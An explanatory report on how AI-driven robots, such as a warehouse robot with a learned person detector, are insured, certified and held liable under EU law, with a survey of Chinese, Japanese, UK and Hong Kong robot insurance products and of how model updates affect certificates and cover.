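The forecasts were very wide for cities where Waymo had no driving record. In Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a factor of 250. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all below the rate in every city where Waymo was already driving, which suggests the model underestimates crash rates in new cities. Jang also treats each software release as an abrupt change in the insured risk, which makes miles driven on earlier releases even less useful for pricing.

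A warehouse robot differs from a Waymo car much more than driving in Miami differs from driving in Phoenix. It injures people by crushing a foot or dropping a box, and there is no obvious way to convert its hours in a crowded aisle into miles. The Swiss Re study also had a benchmark for human drivers, based on a huge number of car insurance claims. Insurers have records of injuries to warehouse workers, but these mix injuries caused by a colleague with strained backs and falls from ladders, so they do not show how often a human picker hurts someone else.

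The method applies to robots better than the numbers do. Robot makers could publish hours near people by site and software version, and insurers could match claims to those hours. They would need to define their terms carefully. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, IIHS judged only 22% serious enough for a person to report. A robot fleet that logs every scraped shelf as an incident would look much worse than one that logs only injuries.

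### When a test report becomes evidence

The maker's insurer must also consider what happens to test results after an accident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The date applies to each individual robot, so one sold in 2027 is covered even if its design is older. Member states must write the rules into national law.

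An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so the supplier of a model trained to detect people can be liable alongside the maker of the robot. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a maker that builds it into a robot is still liable for the whole robot.

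A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The damage can include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the warehouse could not claim under it for its broken shelves. The maker cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but it can agree with its suppliers and customers on who bears the cost afterwards.

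Claimants would struggle to prove a defect in a neural network from the outside, and two parts of the Directive help them. The first lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds if the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets, but a red-team report on the detector that failed would be an obvious request.

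The second is a set of presumptions, which the maker can rebut. The court presumes a defect if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This rule seems likely to apply to a learned detector.

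If a red team found that the detector missed the kneeling cleaner in 10 of 50 trials, and the maker sold the robot without fixing the problem, the report would show after an accident that the danger was known. The maker would also lose the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If the maker withheld the report, the presumption would apply instead.

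This gives makers some reason to test less or to write less down. That would be a bad strategy, because the Machinery Regulation requires a risk assessment and a technical file, and a maker with no test results would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. A report that records the failure, the repair and 300 clean repeat trials is much better evidence. An underwriter should therefore ask what the maker did about each finding. A customer that hides a serious finding also risks losing its cover, because insurers in many countries can reduce or refuse payment if a customer withheld important information.

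Claims can also arrive late. The right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. An insurer may have to pay for a claim made after it stopped covering the maker, depending on how the policy defines the insured event.

### Accumulation

So far the calculation has treated claims as separate events. Accumulation means many losses from one cause, and it can make an insurer refuse a robot whose average loss is low. An insurer that covers 10,000 robots at many different customers could average 20 claims a year in two ways. Accidents could happen independently, or, in a deliberately severe example, all claims could come from a fault in shared software that has a 1% chance of occurring each year and causes 2,000 claims when it does.

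| | Independent accidents | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | 20 | 20 |
| Average cost per year | 1 million dollars | 1 million dollars |
| Cost in a typical year | About 1 million dollars | Nothing |
| Cost in the worst year of 100 | About 1.6 million dollars | 100 million dollars |

The expected loss is 100 dollars per robot in both cases. But the insurer facing the shared fault must have 100 million dollars available, from its own capital or through reinsurance. If that money costs 8% a year, it adds 800 dollars per robot, eight times the expected loss. Customers may not pay that, and a small insurer may be unable to raise the money at any price. A long record without claims is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even with the shared fault, 99 years out of 100 would have no claims.

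Shared faults already occur in driverless fleets. Madhok reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026 after some entered closed motorway construction zones and kept driving at speed. No injuries were reported. Madhok describes the simultaneous failure of thousands of robots as still speculative, though a faulty update, a cloud outage or a security flaw could cause it.

An insurer can limit its accumulation only if it knows which customers share software. Robots of different brands may use the same detector, or control policies adapted from the same base model. CSIS considers insurers' inability to see such overlaps the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. It compares a failure in a widely used model to terrorism or a pandemic, because many unrelated policyholders would be hit at once and the usual pooling of risk would not work. CSIS is writing mostly about generative AI, but insurers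 of robots face the same problem when robots share models.

One advantage of physical robots is that someone can switch them off. If the 2,000 claims built up evenly over 100 working hours, stopping every affected robot after one hour would limit them to 20. An underwriter would therefore want to know who can stop the fleet remotely, how quickly they would notice a pattern of accidents, and whether updates go to a few robots first. The insurer can also cap its total payment for losses from one cause, which protects its capital but leaves customers without full cover in the year they need it most.

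## What insurance can be bought for AI-driven robots, and what does it require?

Insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI-driven robots. Chinese insurers began in the autumn of 2025, and products for Hong Kong, Japan and the United Kingdom followed in 2026. Most of these policies pay to repair the robot. Some also cover injuries to other people, though often through a separate contract.

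### CPIC's contracts in Ningbo

The property insurer CPIC (太保产险) launched its humanoid robot insurance through its Ningbo branch. (Re)in Asia's *CPIC rolls out China’s first dedicated insurance for humanoid robot applications* (2025) describes cover for the robot, injured people and damaged property, for periods as short as a day. CPIC's definition of "humanoid" includes wheeled robots that can perceive and make decisions, so the warehouse robot would qualify.

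The cover consists of several contracts. The main one, 太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）条款* (2026), is for owners, managers and users, and pays only for damage to the robot. It has two parts, and the customer can buy either or both. The first covers natural disasters and accidents such as fires, but excludes design faults and mistakes by the customer's staff. The second covers sudden damage from design faults, staff mistakes and any other cause the contract doesn't exclude. The second part would probably pay if the robot's learned control policy drove it off a loading dock, unless the maker was liable for the damage.

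To cover injured people, an operator has to add a third-party liability rider, 太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加第三者责任保险条款* (2026). A second rider, 太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用综合保险（2025 版）附加周边财产损失保险条款* (2026), covers the operator's own property around the robot. If the warehouse robot failed to stop, broke a visiting contractor's wrist and tipped into a shelf, the main contract would pay for the robot, the first rider for the wrist and the second for the shelf. An operator with only the main contract would have to pay the contractor from its own funds or claim on its general liability policy.

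Makers buy a different contract, 太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用责任保险条款* (2026). It covers injuries and damage caused by a quality defect while a customer is using the robot. It excludes recalls, user error, and accidents caused by the user's modifications. An optional add-on, 太保产险's *（宁波地区）人形机器人应用责任保险附加修理、退换费用保险条款* (2026), covers the cost of repairing, replacing or taking back the damaged robot.

The maker's contract requires the claim to come from the robot's owner, manager or user, so it is unclear what happens if the injured contractor claims directly from the maker. The contract also doesn't define a quality defect. CPIC's contract for operators defines a defect as a failure to meet national or industry standards for materials, equipment or workmanship. If the same definition applied to makers, a detector that overlooks kneeling cleaners might not be defective, because no standard limits how many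 people it may miss.

The maker's premium is the robots' sale value multiplied by a rate. Unless CPIC adjusts that rate, the premium, like a flat daily price, does not depend on how often the robots meet people. *Chinese Insurers Roll Out Policies for Humanoid Robots* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, criticises Chinese robot insurance for giving too little weight to how often customers use the machines, which makes premiums artificially low.

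CPIC asks for little evidence before it sells these contracts. Under the maker's contract, the robot must meet the recognition standards of national or provincial authorities, but the contract names no standard and requires no test report. The operator's contract doesn't have that condition, but it requires customers to submit documents with a claim, including a product test report, a certificate and the robot's control records. CPIC can ask questions before the sale, and the customer must answer them truthfully, but the contract doesn't list them.

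Test results can still affect whether the operator gets paid. The contract excludes losses from shortcomings that the operator knew or should have known about before the cover began. An operator that has read a red-team report about a robot falling off ramps may therefore have no cover for such a fall.

### Cover for faults in the AI

PICC, another large Chinese insurer, sells a package of robot damage and third-party liability insurance. zhangxinyue reports that it was the first in China to cover robots' system crashes caused by cyberattacks and faulty algorithms. But a robot can make a wrong decision without crashing. If the warehouse robot's detector mistakes a kneeling cleaner for a pallet, the software is still running normally, so the advertised cover for algorithms doesn't establish whether PICC would pay for the cleaner's injury. The liability part of the package might pay anyway,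 since an accident has happened. PICC also excludes "intentional malicious manipulation", which is hard to reconcile with cover for cyberattacks, because most cyberattacks involve such manipulation.

Few coverage limits are public. In November 2025, PICC's Suzhou branch issued a liability policy that pays up to 1 million yuan (about 140,000 dollars), mainly for accidents with delivery robots. That may cover a broken wrist but probably not a lifelong disability. PICC also insures a leasing company's several hundred humanoids, paying up to nearly 400,000 yuan per robot for repairs after a collision or a broken drive (薛, 2026, *人形机器人“上保险” 护航具身智能走出实验室*, China Securities Journal).

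Humanoids have almost no claims history. PICC told the newspaper that it prices them by starting with data on industrial, service and special-purpose robots, then considering the humanoid's safety, workplace and repair costs. It also visits laboratories and factories to give robots a "check-up" with makers and researchers. Of the Chinese insurers, PICC comes closest to basing its prices on evaluations, but there is no published pass mark.

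Ping An, the third large insurer in this market, covers risks in operation, production and research. Its contracts combine basic and optional modules, and 薛 reports that they allow the insurer to review the price regularly against actual losses. A customer with few accidents might therefore pay less over time, but the reduction would depend on its claims record rather than its test results. (Re)in Asia's *Humanoid Robots* also lists a Ping An pilot that combines insurance with leasing, but the pilot's terms are not publicly known.

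Other Chinese contracts describe an AI fault in quite different ways, and the differences could decide who pays for the kneeling cleaner's injury:

- 太保产险's *广东省（不含深圳）人工智能系统责任保险条款* (2026), which CPIC sells in Guangdong province, covers injuries from an AI system's uncontrollable "fault or malfunction". The insurer could argue that a working detector that misreads a scene has not malfunctioned.
- 众安保险's *智能控制系统责任保险条款（互联网版）*, from the online insurer ZhongAn, covers defects in a control system's design or operation, as well as lost signals and cyberattacks. A blind spot in a trained network fits this description better.
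- 中华财险's *人工智能系统产品责任保险条款*, from China United, covers accidents involving an insured AI product without first requiring a malfunction. However, it excludes products that the maker did not inspect before sale or that failed the inspection.

The contracts also differ on testing. CPIC's Guangdong contract covers people who take part in tests, so a maker could use it to insure staff who walk towards its robots in tests. China United's contract excludes losses from products while they are being used as test items.

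ZhongAn (众安保险) covers damage to the robot itself under a separate contract, *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026). It excludes damage from design faults and cyberattacks. It also does not pay if the robot has failed a maintenance check required by its maker, lacks its factory-fitted security module, or runs without legally required safeguards. Like CPIC's contract for makers, it insures only robots that meet official recognition standards. Most of these conditions matter only after an accident, when the insurer investigates whether it has to pay.

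Model clauses could make the contracts easier to compare. In March 2026, the Insurance Association of China announced it would promote such clauses for humanoid robots, according to Asia Insurance Review's *China's insurance association plans to introduce model clauses for humanoid robot insurance* (2026). (Re)in Asia's *China moves to standardise clauses amid early-stage humanoid robot risks* (2026) describes the background as fast-changing technology, few past losses, and disputes over who is at fault. A common definition of an AI fault would help with the disputes, but insurers would still need to collect the loss data.

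An industry alliance in Hangzhou has tried to settle fault with standard contracts between insurers and robotics firms. Under these contracts, makers are responsible for technical defects and users for improper operation. This works for a loose bolt or an overloaded robot. It is less helpful if the robot's person detector was trained mostly on standing adults and the warehouse lets cleaners kneel in the aisles, because the maker and the user can each blame the other.

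### Hong Kong, Japan and the United Kingdom

Zurich and the insurance platform YAS include cover in the sale and servicing of robots from the company Axonex in Hong Kong. They tailor the cover to the setting, because robot accidents among shoppers differ from those on a construction site. *Zurich, YAS launch embedded robotics insurance in Hong Kong* (Lisay, 2026) reports that the cover pays for repairs and for the deductibles on related policies. If a robot injures a shopper, the main claim would therefore still go to the shopping centre's ordinary liability insurer.

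Tokio Marine & Nichido has sold a policy for "physical AI" robots in Japan since November 2026. It covers repairs and the damages a company owes if a malfunctioning robot harms someone, according to 이 (2026), in *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans größter Versicherer für Versicherung für KI-gesteuerte Roboter ein*, says it is for companies whose robots work autonomously.

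Tokio Marine HCC International and the broker Adrian Flux launched what they call Britain's first household policy for domestic humanoids (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Tokio Marine launches humanoid robot coverage*). It covers theft of the robot and damage to it, sudden damage to the home, and the owner's liability if the robot injures someone. It also pays for emergency recovery or "safe disablement" after a malfunction (Simms, 2026, *Top 100 Broker teams up with TMHCCI on first humanoid robot cover*).

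The insurer cannot have much experience of such accidents in British homes, because domestic robots are expected there only from 2027, according to Beinsure's *Tokio Marine HCC launches first humanoid robot home insurance* (2026).

In the United States, the specialist firm Koop arranges liability and other business insurance for robotics companies. Elsewhere in the West, most operators still rely on general liability insurance, and most makers rely on product liability insurance.

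### Performance cover

Performance cover pays when a model performs below an agreed level, even without the accident, theft or breakdown that the products above require. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells it under the name aiSure. A developer can use it to back a guarantee to its customers, and a company that relies on its own model can use it to cover losses when the model underperforms.

The payout depends directly on the model's results, so the insurer has to examine the model before setting a price. It needs to know how the developer built and tested the model, and how much the results might vary on new data. CSIS gives the example of an AI tool for screening mortgages, whose performance Munich Re insures after evaluating the tool. The well-known uses of aiSure involve software of this kind, and no use with a robot is publicly known.

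Insurance that backs a performance guarantee could work for a robot's ordinary tasks. Suppose the maker of a warehouse robot guarantees that it will complete at least 97.5% of its picks each month. In 2,000 test picks it completes 98.5%, with a 95% interval of about 97.9% to 99.0%. If the customer's warehouse resembles the test site, the insurer will probably pay little. With the same success rate in only 200 picks, the interval would be 95.7% to 99.7%, and the insurer would want a higher premium. If the robot completes 96% of 100,000 picks in a month, it falls 1,500 picks short of the guarantee. At an agreed 2 dollars per missing pick, the insurer pays 3,000 dollars.

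In this example, test results directly affect the price. A few thousand trials are enough because failed picks are common and cost little, whereas showing that the robot rarely fails to stop for people can take millions of hours. But performance cover protects the customer only against poor work, so it pays nothing if the robot completes 99% of its picks and crushes someone's foot. A maker could insure a safety metric instead, but the customer would have to be able to count failures reliably, and robots don't log the people they fail to detect.

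### Does any price depend on test results?

The table compares the main products. "Not publicly known" means that no price, limit or entry requirement is public, though the insurer may well have one.

| Product | Who can buy it | What it pays for | Price or limit | Evidence at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPIC Ningbo, for operators | Owners, managers and users | Robot damage; injuries and nearby property through riders | Agreed with each customer | None listed in the contract |
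| CPIC Ningbo, for makers | Makers of robots and parts | Injuries and damage from quality defects | Sale value × a rate | Robot meets official recognition standards |
| PICC | Operators, leasing firms and others | Robot damage, liability, some software faults and cyberattacks | Examples: 1 million yuan for liability; nearly 400,000 yuan per robot for repairs | Joint check-ups; no published pass mark |
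| Ping An | Robotics companies | Risks in operation, production and research | Insurer reviews price against losses | Not publicly known |
| ZhongAn, robot damage | Makers, owners, managers and users | Robot damage | Agreed with each customer | Robot meets official recognition standards |
| Zurich and YAS | Companies using Axonex robots | Repairs and deductibles | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
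| Tokio Marine & Nichido | Companies | Repairs and damages owed to others | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Tokio Marine HCC and Adrian Flux | Households | Robot, home and personal liability | Not publicly known | Not publicly known |
| Munich Re aiSure | Developers and users of AI models | Shortfall against an agreed measure | Agreed with each customer | Munich Re's own evaluation |

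No published price for a robot policy depends on a test result. PICC's rates may reflect its check-ups in practice, but no insurer publishes a discount for makers that reduce the number of people their detectors miss.

A robot maker may need insurance to sell its robots. The founder of a Chinese robotics firm said that customers in Europe and Australia insist on it before they use the machines (An, 2025, *Chinese Insurers Move Into Robot Liability Market*).

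### Would an AI exclusion apply to a robot?

Some insurers are launching robot policies, but many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business insurance. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

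An exclusion's wording determines whether it affects the warehouse robot. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. But these exclusions concern *generative* AI, defined roughly as a trained model that can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code.

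The robot's person detector only labels what its cameras see, so an injury caused by its mistake seems to fall outside that definition. The learned policy that moves the arms is harder to classify. It produces movements from images and instructions, and an insurer could call a movement a response. The warehouse operator would reply that every example on the list is a kind of media or code. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour, so the operator probably has the better argument, though it might have to go to court to win.

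The operator's position would be weaker if the maker added a general language model to interpret instructions. If that model misunderstood a request and the robot dropped a box on someone, the insurer could plausibly argue that the injury arose from generative AI.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI. The robot's learned policy and the detector would clearly fall under it. But Berkley wrote it for insurance that covers company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits, and such insurance doesn't normally pay for a broken wrist. The same wording in a general liability policy would leave the warehouse operator with almost no cover for injuries its robot causes.

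### What older policies still cover

Many business policies do not mention AI but cover it by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. A general liability policy that covers accidental injuries will usually pay whether an engineer programmed the robot's movement or a trained model produced it. CSIS also says it is generally agreed that existing business policies cover AI.

*AI相关风险，能落入传统保险的保障范围吗？* (章, 2026), a note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that companies often have to claim on such policies because few products are designed for algorithmic risks. It found no public case in China of an insurer refusing a claim because AI was involved. This is mildly encouraging, but there may have been few claims so far.

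American general liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the claim arrives later. If a robot injures a contractor in December and the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal in January, the old policy should still pay. The Chinese liability contracts for makers of robots and AI systems instead require the first claim to arrive during the policy period. A maker that lets such a contract lapse could lose cover for a past accident, unless its next insurer agrees to cover earlier events.

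### Are insurers retreating?

CSIS argues that American insurers are withdrawing from AI risk and that this could severely slow adoption, since many companies will not do what they cannot insure. Its figures show that insurers are obtaining permission to exclude AI, but not how many customers have lost cover, and CSIS describes many insurers as securing an option for future renewals. Much of its evidence also concerns disputes unlike a robot accident, such as copyright claims and a lawsuit over a chatbot's role in a suicide. Insurers have covered injuries caused by machinery for decades, and have less reason to abandon that business than to avoid a new kind of lawsuit.

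The new robot policies are only limited evidence against a general retreat by insurers. An insurer can lose at most the price of the robot on a repair, so repairs are the easiest part of the risk to cover. The one public liability limit, PICC's 1 million yuan, is far below the $329 million a Florida jury awarded in the Tesla case. Even the specialist AI policies that CSIS describes cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

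The Chinese products may also reflect government policy as much as insurers' confidence that they understand the risk. CSIS says China uses insurance to speed up AI adoption, and 章 notes that four government bodies recently called for faster development of technology insurance. Insurers encouraged in this way may sell policies before they know how to price them.

In Europe and the United States, a warehouse operator's general liability policy is still the one most likely to pay if a robot injures a visitor. The operator should tell the insurer about the robot, ask for written confirmation that the policy covers injuries the robot causes, and check every renewal for a new definition of AI.

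## What happens to the certificate and the policy when the model is updated?

Suppose a notified body certified the warehouse robot's person detector on 1 March 2027. That October, the maker retrains the network on 30,000 more images of people kneeling and bending, and plans to send the new version to every robot overnight. The cameras, stop logic and brakes stay the same. The new detector is probably better, but nobody outside the company has examined it, and the assessor and the underwriter based their decisions on the old one.

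### Telling the notified body

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires the maker to inform the notified body of changes to the certified type that may affect its conformity with the safety requirements. Such changes need additional approval, which the body issues as an addition to the original certificate. Retraining can alter the network's response to any image, so the maker has to report it, even if the maker considers it an improvement.

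Until the addition arrives, the maker cannot sell robots with the new version, because every robot sold under the certificate must match the certified type. The text is less clear about robots already in use. They matched the type when the maker sold them, and the rules on certificates do not expressly forbid the maker from changing them afterwards. A cautious maker would still wait for the addition before updating them, and an underwriter could require the maker to wait.

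However, the Regulation sets no deadline for the notified body to review a change, so cleaners could spend months near robots with a known blind spot while the maker waits. The maker would have to protect the cleaners some other way, such as by keeping the robots out of the aisles during cleaning. If the blind spot means the robots do not meet the requirements, the maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall them.

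Full quality assurance may suit frequent retraining better. Under that procedure, the maker reports intended changes to its quality system, and the notified body decides whether to reassess it. A new network produced by the approved training and testing process does not by itself change the system. The body audits the process regularly and can also make surprise visits and test products.

All this assumes that a frozen detector counts as "self-evolving". If it does not, a maker that builds its own detector into the robot has no certificate to update and revises its risk assessment and technical file alone.

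### Substantial modification

A different rule determines when a machine needs a new conformity assessment after sale. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that meets three conditions:

- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk
- it requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength

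The overnight update almost certainly falls outside this definition, because the maker planned it and it requires no new guard. If the new detector turned out to be worse, the maker would presumably go back to the old one rather than add a guard. The duty to inform the notified body therefore covers far more updates than the rule on substantial modification.

The definition matters more when a user changes the robot. Suppose the warehouse's own engineers retrain the detector on local images. The detector starts to miss people in dark aisles, so the engineers have to add a laser scanner and reprogram the stop. The warehouse operator now counts as the manufacturer, so it must declare on its sole responsibility that the robot conforms, and use a notified body if the detector falls under item 6. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* explains that users and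 makers previously had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment.

If the engineers retrain the detector and the change doesn't require a new guard, the operator may avoid these duties despite having changed a safety function. Importers and distributors, by contrast, count as manufacturers as soon as they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance. Either way, the maker should lock the detector, because the Regulation requires makers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules where this could be hazardous.

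### Which test results still count?

When the maker reports the new version, the notified body must carry out the relevant tests "where necessary in the light of the changes made". The Regulation does not list those tests, so the notified body has to decide which of the old results still apply.

| Evidence for the old version | Value after retraining |
|---|---|
| Failure rates of cameras, computer and brakes | Unchanged if the hardware is the same |
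| Braking distances | Unchanged |
| Reaction time | Needs checking, especially if the network is larger |
| How often people kneel in the aisles | Unchanged, because it describes the site |
| The red team's list of failures | Useful as a list of scenes to repeat |
| Camera recordings of staged approaches | The examiner can run the new network on them |
| Number of people missed | Describes only the old version |

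The same recordings can test both versions because a detector's output does not change what the camera saw up to that moment. An examiner can run both versions on 10,000 recorded approaches in an afternoon and compare the results person by person. Suppose the old version missed 40 people and the new one misses 25. The new version may have found 35 of the original 40 but missed 20 others whom the old one detected. If most of those 20 were carrying boxes, the update has replaced one blind spot with another, which the lower total does not show.

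Recordings also become less useful as a test if the maker trains on them. A network trained on pictures of the test cleaners will probably detect them, but that is little evidence that it will detect other cleaners. The notified body could keep some recordings secret and add new people for each test. Recordings can't be used to test an updated picking policy, because a new policy moves the arms differently and so changes what the cameras see next.

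An update weakens evidence about rare failures most. With the conservative Bayesian method, an assessor who was 90% confident that the detector met its designers' goal needed 0.8 million hours of testing without a failure. If the assessor had that confidence in the old version and gives the new one an 80% chance of being at least as good, confidence starts at 72% and the test grows to 2.2 million hours, or about three years for 100 robots. A maker that retrains every three months could not finish the test before the next update.

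A separate ultrasonic sensor helps because its miss rate stays the same when the network changes. But the safety case also relied on the sensor and the network missing different people. The new network might miss the same people the sensor misses, so the examiner has to check again whether the two still miss different people.

### Five years from the date of issue

The five-year limit on a type-examination certificate runs from the date of issue, even if the certificate is issued before the law applies, according to sheet CNB/M/00.518 from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery. A certificate dated 1 October 2026 therefore expires by 1 October 2031, although the maker cannot use it until nearly four months after it is issued.

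Adding new versions to a certificate does not appear to extend its validity. The maker must apply to renew the certificate of 1 March 2027 between 12 and 6 months before it expires. If the certificate runs for the full five years, that means between March and September 2031. If nothing relevant has changed, the body renews it without new tests.

The certificate can also become outdated while the robot stays the same. The notified body must follow the state of the art and tell the maker if advances make further investigation necessary. If the notified body concludes that the certificate is no longer valid, it withdraws the certificate, and the maker must stop selling that type.

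Older designs still on sale may need a supplementary certificate for AI safety. Suppose a company has a certificate under the old Directive for a laser scanner that detects people, and now adds a trained network to filter out false alarms. The European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that a notified body must assess the new AI requirements if the product falls under Part A of the law's list. For a product in Part B, the company would not need the extra certificate if it fully applied suitable harmonised standards.

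### What the robot has to record

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload, but records of self-evolving machines' safety decisions for only one year after collection.

Suppose the updated robot injures a contractor in November 2027, and the contractor sues in early 2029. The version log still shows which detector was running, but the maker may already have deleted the record of its decisions. Section 1.2.1 also does not require anyone to keep a copy of the old network, and the Regulation defines source code as the "currently installed version" of the software. Without a copy, no expert can test how the old detector would have responded to the scene. An underwriter should ask the maker to archive every version it releases and to preserve the decision data after any accident.

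Makers can already find some guidance on the version log in the Guide's new chapter on software corruption, according to IBF Solutions. The draft standard prEN 50742, described in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), also covers logging and evidence collection.

### Monitoring and incident reports from 2028

The Machinery Regulation does not yet require a maker to track systematically how well its robots perform after sale. The maker must test samples or keep a register of complaints only where the risks or circumstances call for it. It must inform the authorities if it has reason to believe that its robots do not conform and they present a risk, so an accident alone may not trigger this duty.

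This will change for high-risk AI by August 2028, when the Commission's delegated acts must apply. The 2026 amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, lists Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act among the rules to carry over. Article 72 requires a monitoring plan and requires performance data to be actively collected and analysed throughout a system's life. For the detector, staff might review a sample of video from every site and compare how many people it missed before and after each update.

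Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. The general deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. During its investigation, the company must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that releases a new detector the night after an accident without first informing the authorities could break this rule.

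The delegated acts must also reflect Article 17, which calls for procedures to manage modifications, and Article 19, which requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 what the Digital Omnibus on AI changes*, the practical effect will depend on the content of the acts. They could, for instance, keep the AI Act's deadlines or set different ones for machinery.

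### Telling the insurer

The warehouse operator may also have to tell its insurer about the update. A change of risk is material if it would affect the insurer's decision to provide cover or the terms it would offer. The duty to report one during the policy period, and the penalty for failing to do so, vary by country:

- **Germany.** The customer may not increase the risk without the insurer's consent, and must promptly report an increase that happens without its involvement. The insurer can refuse to pay after a deliberate breach and reduce the payment after gross negligence, but generally not if the change played no part in the loss.
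- **China.** The customer must report a significant increase in risk as the contract requires. If it does not, the insurer need not pay for losses caused by that increase.
- **United Kingdom.** There is no general duty to report changes before renewal, but many business policies add one. At renewal, the customer must present the risk fairly. If it carelessly fails to do so, and the insurer would have charged 500 pounds instead of 400, the insurer can pay 80% of a claim.

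These rules are hard to apply to retraining, which usually aims to reduce the risk. The operator may not know whether it did, or even that the maker installed a new version overnight. The insurer may find out about the update only after an accident, for example from the control records that CPIC's contract for operators requires with a claim. The operator should therefore agree with its insurer in advance which changes to report. It would make sense to include a new person detector, a higher top speed and visitors in the aisles, but probably not a new map of the shelves.

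The maker knows about every update. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, it can be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Its liability insurer therefore has good reason to ask for the release schedule.

### Cover linked to the software version

Some insurance already depends on data from a machine or the state of its software. Many car insurers set premiums using telematics, which is driving data sent from the vehicle. Chubb has offered a cyber insurance term under which customers bear a growing share of a loss if they leave a known software weakness unrepaired for more than 45 days. ZhongAn's robot contract excludes robots that fail a required maintenance check. But no robot policy is publicly known to change its price or cover with the version of the learned model, so the following is a proposal.

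The policy could list the approved version of the detector, and each robot could report its version, hours and emergency stops. A new version would get full cover once the maker had supplied the addition to the certificate, the comparison on recorded approaches and the results of a trial on a few robots. Until then, the insurer might pay no more than $250,000 per claim. A gradual release would also limit accumulation, since a faulty version would reach 20 robots before 10,000.

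Such a trial can detect only large faults. At the busier customer's rate of one encounter every 10 hours, 20 robots would meet people about 770 times in four weeks. Even if the robots stopped every time, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.4%. Someone would also have to check the video for people the robots missed.

The underwriter also has to decide how much of the claims record from earlier versions to count. The fleet of 200 robots that works 800,000 hours a year had an upper limit of 3 claims a year after one clean year. With monthly updates, each version runs for only about 67,000 hours, so counting only the current version's clean record would raise the limit to 36 claims a year. That is too pessimistic if most updates are small. Comparing each version with the previous one on the same recordings would give the underwriter some basis for a figure in between.

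Version-linked cover could also treat customers unfairly, because a warehouse operator often cannot refuse an update. The maker should have to give notice of updates, and the operator should keep its cover if the maker installs a version without permission. If the new version fixes a known danger, full cover for the old one should end after a few weeks, so that the policy doesn't reward operators for delaying the update.

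### Approving changes in advance

When the US Food and Drug Administration approves a medical device, it can also approve a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected effects. The company can then make updates that follow the plan without submitting a new application.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a similar approach in European law. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. Under the Act, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment. The Act makes this explicit for systems that keep learning after sale. The paper recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies are not afraid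 to improve their products.

The argument is strong for a safety function. The maker could fix the detector's blind spot within days instead of leaving cleaners exposed while waiting for an addition to the certificate. It would also have to choose its tests and pass marks before seeing the results, which makes bad results harder to explain away.

The main objection to such a plan is that nobody can list everything retraining might change. A plan can require the same cameras, the same network structure and no more than 25 misses in 10,000 approaches, but a retrained network can meet all these limits and still miss a group of people the previous version detected. Small changes can also add up. If each version may miss 5% more people than the one before, the twelfth update could miss about 80% more than the certified version. A plan should therefore compare every version with the certified one.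 CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial change, but warns that this adds work.

An approved change to one system can also make others perform worse. In CERRE's hospital example, one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and others use its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses and decide when to raise an alarm. An update that follows a declared plan makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its makers tested it with the old scores. On the warehouse robot, if an updated detector reported people slightly later, stop logic tuned to the old timing might no longer work properly.

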